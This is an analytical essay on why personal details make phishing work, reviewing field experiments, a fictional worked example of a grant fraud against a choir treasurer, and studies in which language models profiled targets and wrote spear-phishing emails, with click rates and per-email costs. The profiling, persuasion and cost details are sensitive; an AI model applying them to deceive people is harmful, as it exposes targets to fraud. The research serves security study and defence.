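In a short professional approach, the sender does most of the personalisation before making contact. In *Spear-phishing* (2026), Faye Lipson, a journalist at the UK consumer organisation Which?, describes an invitation from a supposed HR manager at an overseas university, who offered to pay her for a guest lecture. The message accurately described her work on scams, consumer data and financial journalism, praised her writing, and promised to fit around her schedule. The sender could have found these details on her public profile. Lipson thinks the fraudsters almost certainly used AI, though the message alone isn't proof.

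Such a message has to seem relevant immediately, so it makes specific claims about an institution, which the target can check. Lipson, for example, could have asked the university whether it employed the manager. A romance-baiting persona may claim only to be self-employed, recently divorced and fond of cooking, so the target has nobody to call to verify the story. This longer approach needs fewer facts at the start, but it gives the target more time to notice contradictions and to mention the new friend to someone else.

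A professional approach can also unfold slowly. In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025) simulated false recruiters, journalists and funders. They point out that an attacker may initially seek only trust. A first conversation with no sensitive request therefore doesn't show that the contact is genuine.

Some frauds combine the two forms. *Anansi* (2026) describes job scams in which scammers pose as recruiters from well-known companies, write by text message, WhatsApp or Telegram, and offer generous pay for simple online tasks. The study classes these scams as a kind of romance-baiting, although the pretext is work. The scammers need few personal details because many people want extra income. The target can check whether the company lists the job on its own website.

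### A worked example

Helen Marsh is a fictional version of the choir treasurer. A man called Daniel writes to her personal email address and says he works for a small fund that helps amateur choirs pay for rehearsal space. He mentions the hall her choir hires. Both her role and the hall are on the choir's website, but because he knows both, she may infer that he has dealt with the choir before. Helen could look for the fund in the official register of charities and ring the number listed there. She would learn either that the fund doesn't exist or that nobody there knows Daniel.

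Helen replies that the choir could use some help. Daniel asks how it manages its money, and she tells him that she does the accounts alone on Sunday evenings and that the conductor, who usually checks them, is abroad until the end of the month. The only detail he has used is her role as treasurer, which makes it seem natural for a funder to ask her about money. Helen infers that her answers are part of an application. She could stop there and ask for the fund's published application form, then check with the fund's office that it is genuine.

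A few days later, Daniel says that his work email is unreliable and suggests a messaging app. He writes to her there on Sunday evening and mentions that he is doing the accounts for his own club. This matches Helen's Sunday routine, which appears nowhere online, so they seem to have something in common. If she scrolled back, she would find that she had told him about it herself. She could then insist on speaking to him through the fund's main switchboard.

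Daniel next asks Helen to correct a one-page description of the choir. It includes the accurate cost of the hall, which she gave him the week before, and this makes it look as if a real application is nearly finished. The task is harmless, but it gets her used to doing what he asks. Helen could show the page to another committee member, who hasn't spent two weeks talking to Daniel and would probably ask which fund this was and who had checked it.

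Finally, Daniel tells Helen that the fund has approved the grant but the offer will expire on Friday. He says she must confirm the choir's account by signing in to its bank through a page he has sent. He adds that he is sorry the conductor is still away, using another detail he learned from Helen to suggest that she has to decide alone. A funder doesn't need the choir's banking password to pay a grant. Helen could ring the bank on the number printed on the choir's card, and its staff would tell her not to sign in.

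## Why do personal details lower a target's guard?

Helen had several possible reasons to trust Daniel. A funder might well write to a choir treasurer about a hall. He seemed to know the choir, he did his accounts on Sunday evenings as she did, and he had told her about his own club. She may also have paid less attention to the web address of the page he sent while thinking about the grant.

Each reason involves a different mechanism, and the mechanism determines which details a fraudster needs. If liking matters most, the fraudster needs to know Helen's interests, but if familiarity does, a friend's name may be enough. Helen would sign in to the false page in either case, so her compliance alone doesn't reveal the mechanism. To tell the mechanisms apart, researchers have to change one part of an approach and keep the rest the same. The main experiments used messages written by people, so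 their results don't depend on the fluency of language models.

### The message fits what the recipient expects

People can't investigate every message, so they often judge one by whether it makes sense in their current situation. A delivery notice seems ordinary to someone who is waiting for a parcel. Personal details help a fraudster by showing what the target is waiting for. To test this, a researcher could send the same message from an unknown sender to many people, then compare the responses of those whose situation happens to match it with the responses of those whose situation doesn't. The sender would be unfamiliar to everyone, so familiarity couldn't explain a difference.

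Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth (2017), in *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, used a design close to this one. In January 2014 they sent 1,255 students a link to supposed photographs of a New Year's Eve party. The senders were fictitious, and the message contained no facts about the recipient. Recipients clicked the link in 20% of the emails sent and 42.5% of the Facebook messages sent, though the researchers recruited the two groups separately.

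They then asked the students to explain their decisions. Of the 117 who said they had clicked and gave a reason, 27% said the message fitted their situation. One had been waiting for photographs of a company celebration. Of the 502 who said they had not clicked, 39% said the message did not fit their New Year's Eve; some had spent it alone, for example. Some students in both groups therefore decided by comparing the message with their own circumstances. Benenson and colleagues conclude that a well-timed message could make virtually anyone click on a link.

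The most common reason for clicking was curiosity, at 34%. These students knew the photographs could not be meant for them but wanted to see them anyway. Benenson and colleagues warn that the reasons people report may not be their real ones.

A message can fit the recipient's situation without containing anything personal. *Let the weakest link fail, but gracefully* (Burda, 2024) describes an experiment in which staff at a university and a consultancy received an email asking them to register their planned holiday hours. Of 747 employees, 22% submitted login details on a fake page. The researchers excluded another 64 people at the consultancy because they turned out to be immune to this pretext. One version of the email, which claimed to follow up on a staff meeting that had never happened, deceived 15 of 83 people, compared with 19 of 83 for the plain version. The poor fit may have put people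 off, but a difference of four people could easily be chance.

### The sender seems familiar

People also trust a message because of who seems to have sent it. Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Social Phishing*, tested this at Indiana University in April 2005 by sending students aged 18 to 24 the same email and changing only the apparent sender. For one group, the email seemed to come from a friend, whom the researchers had identified from public information on social networks. For the other, it seemed to come from an invented stranger with a university email address. The email linked to a site outside the university that asked for the student's university username and password. The university's own system checked each password, and the researchers did not store it.

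Of the 487 students who got a message that seemed to come from a friend, 349 (72%) entered a valid password, compared with 15 of the 94 (16%) who got one from a stranger. The first rate is 4.5 times the second, and the odds ratio is about 13.

This is strong evidence that a familiar sender matters, because the study counted working passwords, not just clicks. But the 72% figure doesn't apply to students in general, since the researchers chose targets who had published a lot about themselves, to represent typical phishing victims. The stranger also had a university address, which implied a fellow student or member of staff. Jagatic and colleagues suggest this as one reason 16% still complied, so a complete outsider might have obtained fewer passwords.

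Some recipients treated the friend's name as proof of identity. After the researchers revealed the experiment, many students were convinced that someone had broken into their email accounts. They did not know how easily a sender can put another person's name and address on a message.

A sender can seem familiar by accident, too. Benenson and colleagues gave their invented senders some of the most common German names for people of the students' age. Of the students who explained their clicks, 16% thought they knew, or might know, the sender. One had a friend called Sabrina and assumed the message was from her. Half of those who had not clicked said they did not recognise the sender.

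### Why the friend experiment says little about interests

The Indiana experiment shows the value of impersonating someone the target already knows. The researchers used the social-network data only to choose a name for the sender, and both groups received the same text. Writers on personalised phishing often cite the result as evidence of what a fraudster gains by knowing about a target, but the experiment did not test messages from a stranger who knew the student's hobbies, course or favourite band.

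A fraudster who poses as the conductor of Helen's choir exploits the trust that the conductor earned over years of rehearsals, whereas a stranger who only mentions the choir still has to earn her trust. The impersonator needs to know only that Helen and the conductor are connected.

Even this experiment doesn't fully separate familiarity from expectation. Friends often send each other links and strangers seldom do, so the same message also made more sense from a friend. A programming mistake in a third group provides a little more evidence. The researchers meant to send a message that friends had forwarded, but each recipient got one that was addressed to someone else and seemed to have started with the recipient. Although this made little sense, 139 of 260 people (53%) still entered their passwords. Familiar names may work even when the context is wrong, but the comparison is loose because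 the mistake sent these messages to unusually well-connected students.

### More information, or a better person to imitate?

*Modeling memory processes in phishing decision making using instance based learning* (Xu, 2023) describes an experiment with SpearSim, a simulation that Tianhao Xu and colleagues at the University of Washington built to study how attackers use personal information. In each of 28 groups of four students, one student played the attacker and three played office workers. The names and benign emails came from the public archive of the energy company Enron. The workers, who thought the study was about email management, each decided how to handle about 80 emails, including nine attacks per group.

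In half the groups, the attacker knew only basic facts about each worker, such as name, location, birth date and education. In the other half, the attacker also knew about the worker's family, job, banks and colleagues. The workers suspected 44% of the attacks by the less informed attackers and 19% of those by the better informed ones.

*Personalized persuasion* (Xu, Singh and Rajivan, 2023) summarises this result as workers being 2.97 times more vulnerable when attackers had more information. That figure is an odds ratio, so it doesn't mean that three times as many people complied. The share of attacks that escaped suspicion rose by 25 percentage points, from 56% to 81%, or by a factor of 1.4.

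The extra information did not seem to help by making the emails more personal. Among the better informed attackers, those who used several kinds of information did no better than those who used only basic facts. Of all the attacks, 79% included the worker's name, but this made no detectable difference either. Some of these comparisons involved as few as six emails, so they could have missed a real effect.

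The choice of sender had a clearer effect. The odds of a response were 13 times as high for emails posing as a friend, and 26 times as high for emails posing as a co-worker, as for emails posing as a business. Both figures are very uncertain. Based on the published standard errors, the odds ratio for co-workers could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 150. When the analysis adjusted for the apparent sender, the odds ratio for having more information fell to about 2 and was no longer distinguishable from no effect. This suggests that a richer profile helps the attacker partly by revealing whom to imitate.

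But the attackers chose their own disguises, so the emails differed in more than the claimed sender. Many attackers who posed as friends or colleagues used a story about a job application, which was also the most successful story. Better informed attackers also made about 167 more edits on average, and emails with more edits did better. The workers were playing a character, and a "friend" was only that character's friend, so the experiment can show what seems plausible in that role, but not how people respond to the name of someone they love.

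### What a name in the greeting adds

A greeting by name is the smallest form of personalisation. It could lower the recipient's guard by making the sender seem to know them. Benenson and colleagues point out that consumer advice encouraged this inference for years by saying that genuine emails address people by name and fraudulent ones don't. Researchers can test the greeting's effect by changing only the greeting.

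In *Spear Phishing in Organisations Explained*, Bullee, Montoya Morales and colleagues (2017) sent 593 employees an email asking for personal information, and a random half received a version with a personalised opening. According to the University of Twente's *PhD Defence Jan-Willem Bullee* (2017), 28.9% of those who received the personalised version provided the information, compared with 19.3% of those who received the general one. If the two groups were the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 3 to 16 percentage points. Because the employees were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that a personalised opening can raise disclosure, although an opening phrase has room for little more than a name.

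Burda's holiday-hours experiment seems to contradict this result. When the email greeted recipients by first name, 19 of 83 submitted login details, compared with 20 of 83 when it called them colleagues.

| | Without the personal element | With it | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend as apparent sender (Jagatic and colleagues) | 16.0% | 71.7% | 55.7 points | 4.5 | 13.3 |
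| Personalised opening (Bullee and colleagues) | 19.3% | 28.9% | 9.6 points | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| First name in greeting (Burda) | 24.1% | 22.9% | −1.2 points | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Burda's result only weakly contradicts that of Bullee and colleagues, because the 95% confidence interval for Burda's odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 1.92, which includes the 1.7 they found. Burda's groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. The holiday-hours email was also convincing without a name, because it imitated the employer's login page. At the consultancy, emails with a first name got fewer submissions. Burda suggests that official emails there may not normally use first names, so a personal detail can also arouse suspicion.

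Benenson and colleagues found a much larger difference between their experiment and one they ran in 2013. The earlier message greeted students by first name, and 56% of those who got it by email clicked, compared with 20% in the later experiment. They hypothesise that the name was the main reason. However, the two experiments also differed in their participants, their timing and the party mentioned in the messages. Bullee and colleagues, who assigned participants randomly, found a difference of about 10 percentage points, so the name probably doesn't account for the full 36-point difference.

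The name made no apparent difference on Facebook, where 38% clicked in the earlier experiment and 42.5% in the later one. Benenson and colleagues suggest that because anyone on Facebook can see a person's name, using it doesn't imply a prior relationship. If that's right, a personal detail helps the attacker when the recipient thinks a stranger couldn't know it. People who underestimate how much of their information is public would then be easier to deceive with the same detail.

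### Shared interests create liking

People tend to agree to requests from those they like, and they tend to like people who resemble them. The psychologist Robert Cialdini includes this among his principles of persuasion, which Burda uses to classify phishing techniques. Daniel relied on this tendency when he claimed to share Helen's Sunday routine.

A clean test would use an unknown sender and a request equally relevant to everyone. In half the messages, the sender would claim an interest the target shared, and in the rest, one the target did not share. For example, the same funder might mention singing to half the choir treasurers and sailing to the others. If mentioning singing raised compliance more than sailing only in messages about choirs, it might work by making the story more plausible. If it also did so in messages about an electricity bill, a better explanation would be that targets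 liked a sender who shared their interest.

None of these experiments did this, so the evidence on liking is indirect. In Benenson and colleagues' Facebook experiment, half of the false senders had open profiles with photographs, posts and friends. The rest had closed profiles that showed only a name and a default picture. 39% of students clicked on links from open profiles and 46% on links from closed ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. If learning more about a stranger created liking, the open profiles should have drawn more clicks. However, the students may never have looked at the profiles, which did not match anyone's interests.

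Findings about the sender's gender are also hard to interpret. In the Indiana study, 68% of men entered their passwords when the friend was a woman, compared with 53% when the friend was a man. Attraction might explain this, but so might how close the friends were or how often they sent links. Women responded almost equally to men and women. Benenson and colleagues used strangers as senders and found that the sender's gender had no significant effect.

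Burda's team tested the effect of liking by greeting people by their first name. The greeting didn't raise submissions, but this is little evidence about shared interests, because a name doesn't suggest that two people have anything in common. So there is not yet good evidence that knowing someone's hobbies helps a stranger lower that person's guard, except by making a request seem relevant.

### Disclosure invites disclosure

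When one person confides in another, the listener may feel it is only fair to share something personal in return, even if the first person's story was invented.

Reciprocal disclosure is easy to confuse with liking, because people who share confidences often like each other. Researchers could separate the two by having targets chat for the same length of time with equally warm strangers, only some of whom reveal anything about themselves. Targets should reveal more to the strangers who confided in them if disclosure invites disclosure, but about the same amount to both groups if liking is enough.

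A single email can't provide this test because the recipient has no chance to confide in the sender and hear more in return. Burda and colleagues left reciprocity out of their experiment because they considered it more a matter of social pressure than of professional duty. They cited a study of phishing in banking in which emails that used reciprocity deceived fewer people. But reciprocity in that sense means repaying a favour, such as a free gift, rather than answering one personal story with another.

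The romance-baiting victims' accounts of trust built through personal stories fit this explanation, but they can't establish it because they don't show how many other people heard similar stories and revealed nothing. Chatbots could make the explanation easier to test, since they can tell personal stories to some users and not others while keeping the rest of the conversation similar.

### A plausible context draws attention away from warning signs

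Finally, personal details may distract the target. Someone absorbed in a believable story may not check the web address, even if they know how. But a person who enters a password on a fake site may have missed the address, seen it without understanding it, or noticed that it was odd and trusted the sender anyway. To tell these apart, researchers would have to record where people looked and what they understood, with and without the personal details.

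Jagatic and colleagues argue that the social context led students to overlook important clues. The false site's address was clearly not the university's. After students logged in, the site falsely reported that the server was overloaded and asked them to try again later, and some logged in more than 80 times. None of the 17 science students in the stranger group entered a password, compared with 77 of the 96 who seemed to hear from a friend, so it is unlikely that the second group simply lacked the knowledge to be careful.

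However, the two groups may not have had the same opportunity to notice the clues. A student who deleted the stranger's email never saw the false site, so its address couldn't have affected that decision. The published success rates combine opening the link with entering a password. If distraction was the reason, students who reached the site should have been more likely to enter a password when they thought the email came from a friend. If the difference arose before students reached the site, trust in the sender would be enough to explain the result.

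Benenson and colleagues' survey suggests that many people don't rely on technical signs. The link showed a numerical address, which is unusual for a photo-sharing site, but only 20 of the 502 students who had not clicked mentioned it. Four of those who had clicked thought the link was safe because the address belonged to the university. A plausible story may therefore do little to distract people from technical signs, because they would have judged the message by its sender and content anyway.

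Xu followed up SpearSim with an experiment that tracked people's eye movements as they read emails. He built a computer model that predicted each person's decision from their earlier decisions about similar emails. The model predicted decisions better when it compared emails by the meaning people gave them than by the words people had looked at. This fits the idea that people respond to what a message seems to be about. But a successful prediction doesn't establish the cause, and the result doesn't show that personal details drew anyone's eyes away from a warning sign.

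There is little direct evidence that personal details distract people, partly because attention is hard to measure outside a laboratory. Burda's review of 169 articles on social engineering found that experimenters often ignored the target's context and mental processes. The distraction claim is plausible, but these experiments support it less firmly than they support the claims about expectation and familiarity.

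### Are some people more susceptible?

Researchers disagree about how age affects vulnerability. Younger students in Indiana were slightly more likely to give up their passwords, but the difference between year groups was not statistically significant. Benenson and colleagues cite some research in which people aged 18 to 25 were more vulnerable than the middle-aged, and some in which older adults, especially women, were more vulnerable than younger ones. Bullee and colleagues found no effect of age after accounting for length of service. According to CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, their results suggest that young employees with few years of service are the most vulnerable.

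Age may therefore be a proxy for experience of how an organisation normally communicates. In Burda's experiment, 20% of junior university staff submitted login details, compared with 10% of senior staff. At the consultancy, 31% of junior staff and 29% of senior staff did so. Burda suggests that higher staff turnover there may have left senior employees with less experience of the organisation.

The findings on gender conflict too. In Indiana, 77% of women and 65% of men entered a password after getting a message that appeared to come from a friend, while Bullee's experiments and the party-photograph experiment found no significant difference between women and men. The 12-point gender gap in Indiana was also much smaller than the 56-point gap between messages that appeared to come from a friend and those from a stranger.

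Culture and attitudes to authority may also matter. Employees from cultures that more readily accept unequal power were more likely to give Bullee and colleagues their information. But invoking authority had no effect across Bullee's experiments. *Exploring susceptibility to phishing in the workplace*, by contrast, analysed nine simulated emails sent to 62,000 employees and found that signs of authority made people more likely to click.

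Knowing about security does not guarantee safety. Technology students were the least vulnerable group in the Indiana study, yet 36% of them entered a password when the message seemed to come from a friend. In SpearSim, people's answers to a 16-question survey about their security habits did not predict how well they resisted the attacks.

Personality is especially hard to study because its effect may depend on the message. *Study of Student Personality Trait on Spear-Phishing Susceptibility Behavior* (Alhaddad, Mohd and colleagues, 2023) starts from earlier findings that personality traits affect susceptibility. *Spear-Phishing Susceptibility Stemming From Personality Traits* (Eftimie, Moinescu and Racuciu, 2022) used emails designed to exploit particular traits, which tests how well an email suits a person rather than how easily that person is deceived in general. An outgoing person might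 accept a false party invitation and ignore a false tax notice, while an anxious person might do the reverse. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same trait because they used different emails.

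## How much does automated personalisation raise the response to a phishing message?

In the largest field experiment on this question, about 10% of people who received an email personalised by a language model clicked its link, compared with about 6% of similar people who received a generic email. The researchers' headline ratio is larger, close to a tripling, because most of their generic emails went to a different group of people. A much smaller experiment found a gap of more than 40 percentage points, but its generic and personalised messages differed in much more than personal details.

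### The experiment at TU Braunschweig

Czybik and colleagues ran the large experiment at TU Braunschweig, a German technical university, as part of its regular phishing-awareness training. The 7,741 participants included researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. Three earlier trials each reached more than 9,000 people but used fixed messages, so nobody had measured the effect of tailoring each message to its recipient on this scale.

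The researchers searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information linked to 4,010 addresses. They found nothing for the other 3,731, so these employees could only receive generic emails. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to receive an email written by a person and half to receive one written by a model.

Of the 4,010 people with public information, 100 chosen at random received personalised emails from a human writer. Another 600, also chosen at random, received the generic emails, again split evenly between the two kinds. The remaining 3,310 received emails personalised by a model.

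Small language models running on the researchers' own hardware wrote those emails. The models used up to five search results for each person and chose a sender from a list of invented people. Most messages were about academic life, such as a conference or possible collaboration. The researchers read every email before sending it and removed four unsuitable ones, a check that a fraudster might skip.

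The human writer, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing, used the same kind of web pages and the same list of senders. The writer spent five minutes reading about each recipient and two minutes writing.

The generic email written by a human imitated a password notice from the university's file-sharing service, while the one written by GPT-4o invited staff to take part in a survey about communication within the university.

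A week before the first email, all participants received a briefing about the exercise, with a link to training material and instructions to delete anything suspicious, but not the dates of the exercise. People who expect phishing probably click less, and the researchers cite an earlier experiment in which an unwarned group clicked more. The university also exempted the exercise from its spam filter, so the results only show how people respond to messages that reach them. In a separate test, however, the filter stopped almost none of these emails.

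### What the counts show

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate, of messages sent | Click rate, of messages delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a model | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a human | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a human | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

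The model's personalised emails had a published click rate of 10.0% of messages sent, which is 10.4% of messages delivered. The other three published click rates, 24.2%, 3.7% and 4.1%, are shares of messages delivered.

Counting clicks per message delivered instead of per message sent makes only a small difference to the personalised emails' click rate, because nearly all of them arrived. It has a larger effect on the ratio between personalised and generic emails, because many of the generic ones did not arrive. The model's personalised emails drew 2.6 times as many clicks as the generic ones per message delivered, and 3.0 times as many per message sent.

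Czybik and colleagues give a third ratio, 2.74, in their introduction. It compares the click rate for all personalised emails (10.8% of messages delivered) with that for all generic emails (3.9%). The personalised emails include 99 from the human writer, whose success slightly inflates a figure that readers may take as a measure of what models can do.

*AI Goes Phishing*, a press page from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, gives "three times" in its headline and a ratio of 2.4 below it. The page doesn't explain its calculation, but dividing 10.0% by the 4.1% for the human-written generic email gives 2.4. The paper also contains a ratio of 2.4, but that one compares the human writer's personalised emails with the model's.

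### Comparing people who had public information

A larger problem with all of these ratios is that every personalised email went to someone with public information about them, while 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without any. These groups may treat email differently whatever it contains. For example, an address that appears nowhere online might belong to a student assistant who rarely checks it.

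A fairer comparison is between the people who received personalised emails and the 600 people with public information who received generic ones. The researchers chose these 600 at random from the same population, so the two groups should have had similar habits.

| Recipients and email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate, of messages delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information, personalised by a model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
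| Public information, generic by a model | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Public information, generic by a human | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| Public information, both generic emails | 547 | 32 | 5.9% |
| No public information, both generic emails | 3,106 | 112 | 3.6% |

Among people who had public information available about them, personalising the emails raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4% of messages delivered. This is an increase of 4.5 percentage points, or about 1.8 times the rate for generic emails.

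The comparison group produced only 32 clicks, so the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 2 to 7 percentage points for the difference in click rates and about 1.2 to 2.5 for their ratio. Personalisation is therefore likely to have raised the click rate, but the data are compatible with anything from a modest increase to more than a doubling.

People with public information were also more likely to click on a generic email than people without it (5.9% of delivered messages, compared with 3.6%). This difference accounts for about 30% of the original gap between the model's personalised emails and all the generic ones. Unread accounts may explain it. Generic emails failed to arrive at 17% of the addresses without public information, compared with 9% of the others, so the first group probably also included more accounts that still accepted email but that nobody read.

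In Czybik and colleagues' study, the personalised emails drew 2.1 times as many clicks as the password notice but only 1.5 times as many as the survey invitation, which is the fairer comparison. The interval for the second ratio runs from just under 1 to 2.4, so that comparison alone can't rule out that personalisation added nothing. It therefore gives less support to their description of the advantage as consistent whether a human or a model wrote the generic email.

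The average also hides variation, since people with the richest profiles clicked on personalised emails about half as often as everyone else.

### Topic and sender changed too

Even the ratio of 1.8 does not isolate the effect of personal details, because the two groups received different kinds of email. A lecturer in the personalised group received a conference invitation from a named organiser, while a colleague in the comparison group received a password notice. If the lecturer was more likely to click, the reason could be that the email mentioned their research or that academics like conferences.

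The university's earlier training exercises show how much a message's topic can affect the click rate. In 2024 it sent scientific staff a generic password message for Outlook's web version, and 5.3% of delivered messages led to a click. A generic message to other staff about the video service Webex reached 7.0%. These exercises took place at another time and had different participants, but generic click rates at the university ranged from 3.7% to 7.0%, a spread of 3.3 points, which is large relative to the 4.5 points attributed to personalisation.

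The researchers could have isolated the effect of the personal details by sending some people the same conference invitation from the same sender without the personal facts. The University of Twente experiment on personalised openings used this kind of design, but it did not use messages written by models.

Czybik and colleagues argue, as does BIFOLD, that their results understate the danger because the models were small and the participants had been trained and warned. This is convincing for the click rate, which would probably be higher among people who had no warning, but less so for the ratio of clicks on personalised emails to clicks on generic ones. Earlier training had used password notices, so staff may have been unusually good at recognising the generic email, which was also a password notice. In a workplace without such training, more people might click on both kinds of email, and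 the ratio could be smaller.

Click rates also don't show why people clicked. The researchers invited everyone who clicked to complete a short survey, but only 19 of 498 people finished it. Respondents who had received a model's personalised email generally found it plausible and felt little pressure. With so few answers, this is only weak evidence that the emails worked by seeming relevant rather than urgent.

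### A smaller experiment in which a model matched human experts

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reported a much larger effect. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and email lists at universities, in return for a five-dollar gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work, and agreed to receive what the researchers described as targeted marketing emails. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups, each of which received a different kind of email.

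Heiding and colleagues published the final version in a journal in June 2026. It gives the click rates precisely enough to calculate the underlying numbers of people.

| Email | People who clicked | Click rate, of messages sent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
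| Automated, then checked by humans | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The automated emails clearly drew more clicks than the control, by 42 percentage points (interval roughly 17 to 61). Their click rate was about 4.7 times the control's, but the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 14, because only three people in the control group clicked. That range overlaps with the like-for-like estimate from Braunschweig, so the effect of personalisation may differ less between the two experiments than their headline figures suggest.

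The control email was a weak baseline. The researchers took an ordinary spam email from their own inboxes and rewrote it until email programs stopped blocking it. The final version mentioned a seminar, so it had some relevance to people at a university. The automated emails offered each person an opportunity related to their own work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them using instructions based on established principles of persuasion. The control and automated emails therefore differed in writing quality, the appeal of the offer and the amount of personal detail.

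The human experts' email gives further reason to doubt that the personal details caused the gap. The experts wrote one message, an invitation to work as a research assistant on interdisciplinary projects, and sent it to their whole group. They needed to know only that the recipients were students or researchers, yet the message drew as many clicks as emails based on detailed profiles. For this audience, a well-chosen offer seems to have been enough to produce most or all of the gap.

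Participants' explanations suggest that the personal details had some influence. About 40% of those who answered in each automated group said that personalisation had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. But the researchers sorted these answers into categories by discussion, without checking whether people working independently would have sorted them the same way.

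The setting probably raised all the rates. The participants had agreed to receive emails based on information they supplied, so a message about their field fitted their expectations. The employees in Braunschweig, by contrast, had been told to delete anything suspicious. These instructions differed too much to attribute the difference between 54% and 10% to better models.

On the other hand, some participants may never have seen their email. Only 60 of the 101 either clicked or claimed their reward within a week, so the researchers suggest that the true rates could be higher. However, dividing the clicks by 60 would exaggerate the effect, because the 60 include everyone who clicked but may leave out people who read the email and ignored it.

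### How accurate the automated profiles were

An agent built on GPT-4o compiled the profiles for the automated emails. It kept searching the web until it judged that it had enough information, usually after two to five sources. According to Heiding and colleagues, 88% of the profiles were accurate and sufficient. Another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described someone else.

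Profiling the participants was easier than a fraudster's task would be, because they had supplied their affiliation and field, and people at universities are easier to research than most. The researchers graded the profiles themselves. There were only about 50 profiles, so the 4% is roughly two people.

When humans checked the emails before sending them, they corrected the research in 8% of cases and the text in 48%. Three-quarters of the changes to the text were minor, such as replacing a word or two. Fourteen people clicked in each group, which was 56% of those sent a checked email and 54% of those sent an unchecked one. The experiment was too small to show whether human checking helped.

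### Do models write as persuasively as people?

Heiding and colleagues conclude that automated emails performed as well as those written by human experts. Among delivered messages in Braunschweig, the human writer's emails had 2.3 times the click rate of the model's. Differences between recipients are unlikely to explain this gap, because the writer's 100 recipients were randomly selected from people with public information.

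Chance explains part of the disagreement. The smaller experiment's data are consistent with either kind of writer being better by up to about 26 percentage points. The human writer's 14-point advantage in Braunschweig is well within that range. A human advantage of 2.3 times fits less well, because the smaller experiment implies a ratio of at most about 1.7.

The "human experts" in the two studies also had different tasks. In the large Braunschweig experiment, one person read about each recipient and wrote 100 separate emails, so it tests whether a model can spear-phish as well as a person. In the small experiment by Heiding and colleagues, the experts wrote a single email for everyone in their group, so it tests whether automated spear phishing can do as well as a good message to a narrow audience.

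In the smaller comparison, a formatting error expanded the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Of those 11 recipients, 72% (8 people) clicked, compared with 38% (5 people) of the other 13. Without the error, the automated emails might have drawn more clicks than the expert ones, but the groups are too small to tell. It is also unclear why the error would make an email more convincing.

The two studies also used models of different capability. Heiding and colleagues used leading commercial models of 2024, with an agent that could keep searching. Czybik and colleagues chose models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, because they assumed an attacker would avoid commercial services to stay hidden. Their fixed sequence also did not allow further searching.

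The Braunschweig result is the better evidence that a skilled person could outperform small models when both have similar information, but it comes from only one writer. The interval for that writer's click rate is about 17% to 34% of messages delivered, which accounts only for chance variation among recipients. A different researcher might have done much better or worse.

### What a message and a click cost

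Automated phishing emails are so cheap that they may be a better investment than a person who writes better ones. In the Braunschweig study, 4,010 emails cost about 20 dollars for searches and 100 dollars for computing, or 3 cents each, and each email took about 45 seconds. The paper's introduction instead gives a budget of 150 dollars for 3,310 emails, or between 4 and 5 cents each, which is still too little to deter a fraudster.

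The human writer took seven minutes to write each of the 100 emails, or about 29 minutes of skilled work per click. The model's emails cost about 30 cents per click.

Heiding and colleagues report a similar cost of about 4 cents per email. When they did the same work by hand for four people, they spent about 23 minutes researching each person and 10 minutes writing each message. Checking an automated email took them less than 3 minutes on average.

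To estimate the profit, they first multiplied the click rate by the chance that a click leads to payment. No credible estimate of that chance exists, so they used 2.35%, a typical figure from legitimate online marketing. They also assumed that each successful fraud brings in 136 dollars. At a click rate of 54%, an automated email would earn 1.72 dollars on average. After subtracting the cost of the email and one minute of labour at average US wages, the profit is about 66 dollars an hour.

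With the 10.4% click rate from Braunschweig, the same calculation gives earnings of only about 33 cents per email, and the US fraudster loses about 18 dollars an hour compared with ordinary work. A fraudster who could otherwise earn only the global average wage of 2.25 dollars an hour would still make about 15 dollars an hour. Heiding and colleagues' conclusion that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable therefore depends on click rates from an unusually receptive group, and on a figure taken from another source for what happens after the click. However, a system that needed no human time would make money even at a 10.4% click rate.

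### How much the age of the models matters

The models in both experiments are far behind those available in late 2026, so neither result shows what a current system could achieve. Earlier work suggests that automated emails have improved somewhat. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an experiment with 112 people, 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, against 19% to 28% for a generic control. According to Czybik and colleagues, emails that humans wrote using psychological techniques drew clicks from as many as 79% in that experiment. A year later, automated emails did as well as the one written by human experts.

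Heiding, who led both experiments, and colleagues judged that 25% of the 2023 emails needed no changes, compared with 71% of the 2024 emails. These figures rest on their own judgement, and the two experiments used different messages and participants. The click rate for the human experts' emails fell between the experiments by at least as much as the rate for the model's emails rose, so the model's apparent catching-up may be due as much to weaker human emails as to a better model.

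More capable models could help a fraudster most by improving the research on each target. Czybik and colleagues identified poor profiles as the main weakness of their system, and in a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models. There is little reason to treat the human writer's 24.2% as an upper limit on what advanced models might achieve, as Czybik and colleagues do. The writer had only seven minutes per person, and a model could read for much longer at little expense.

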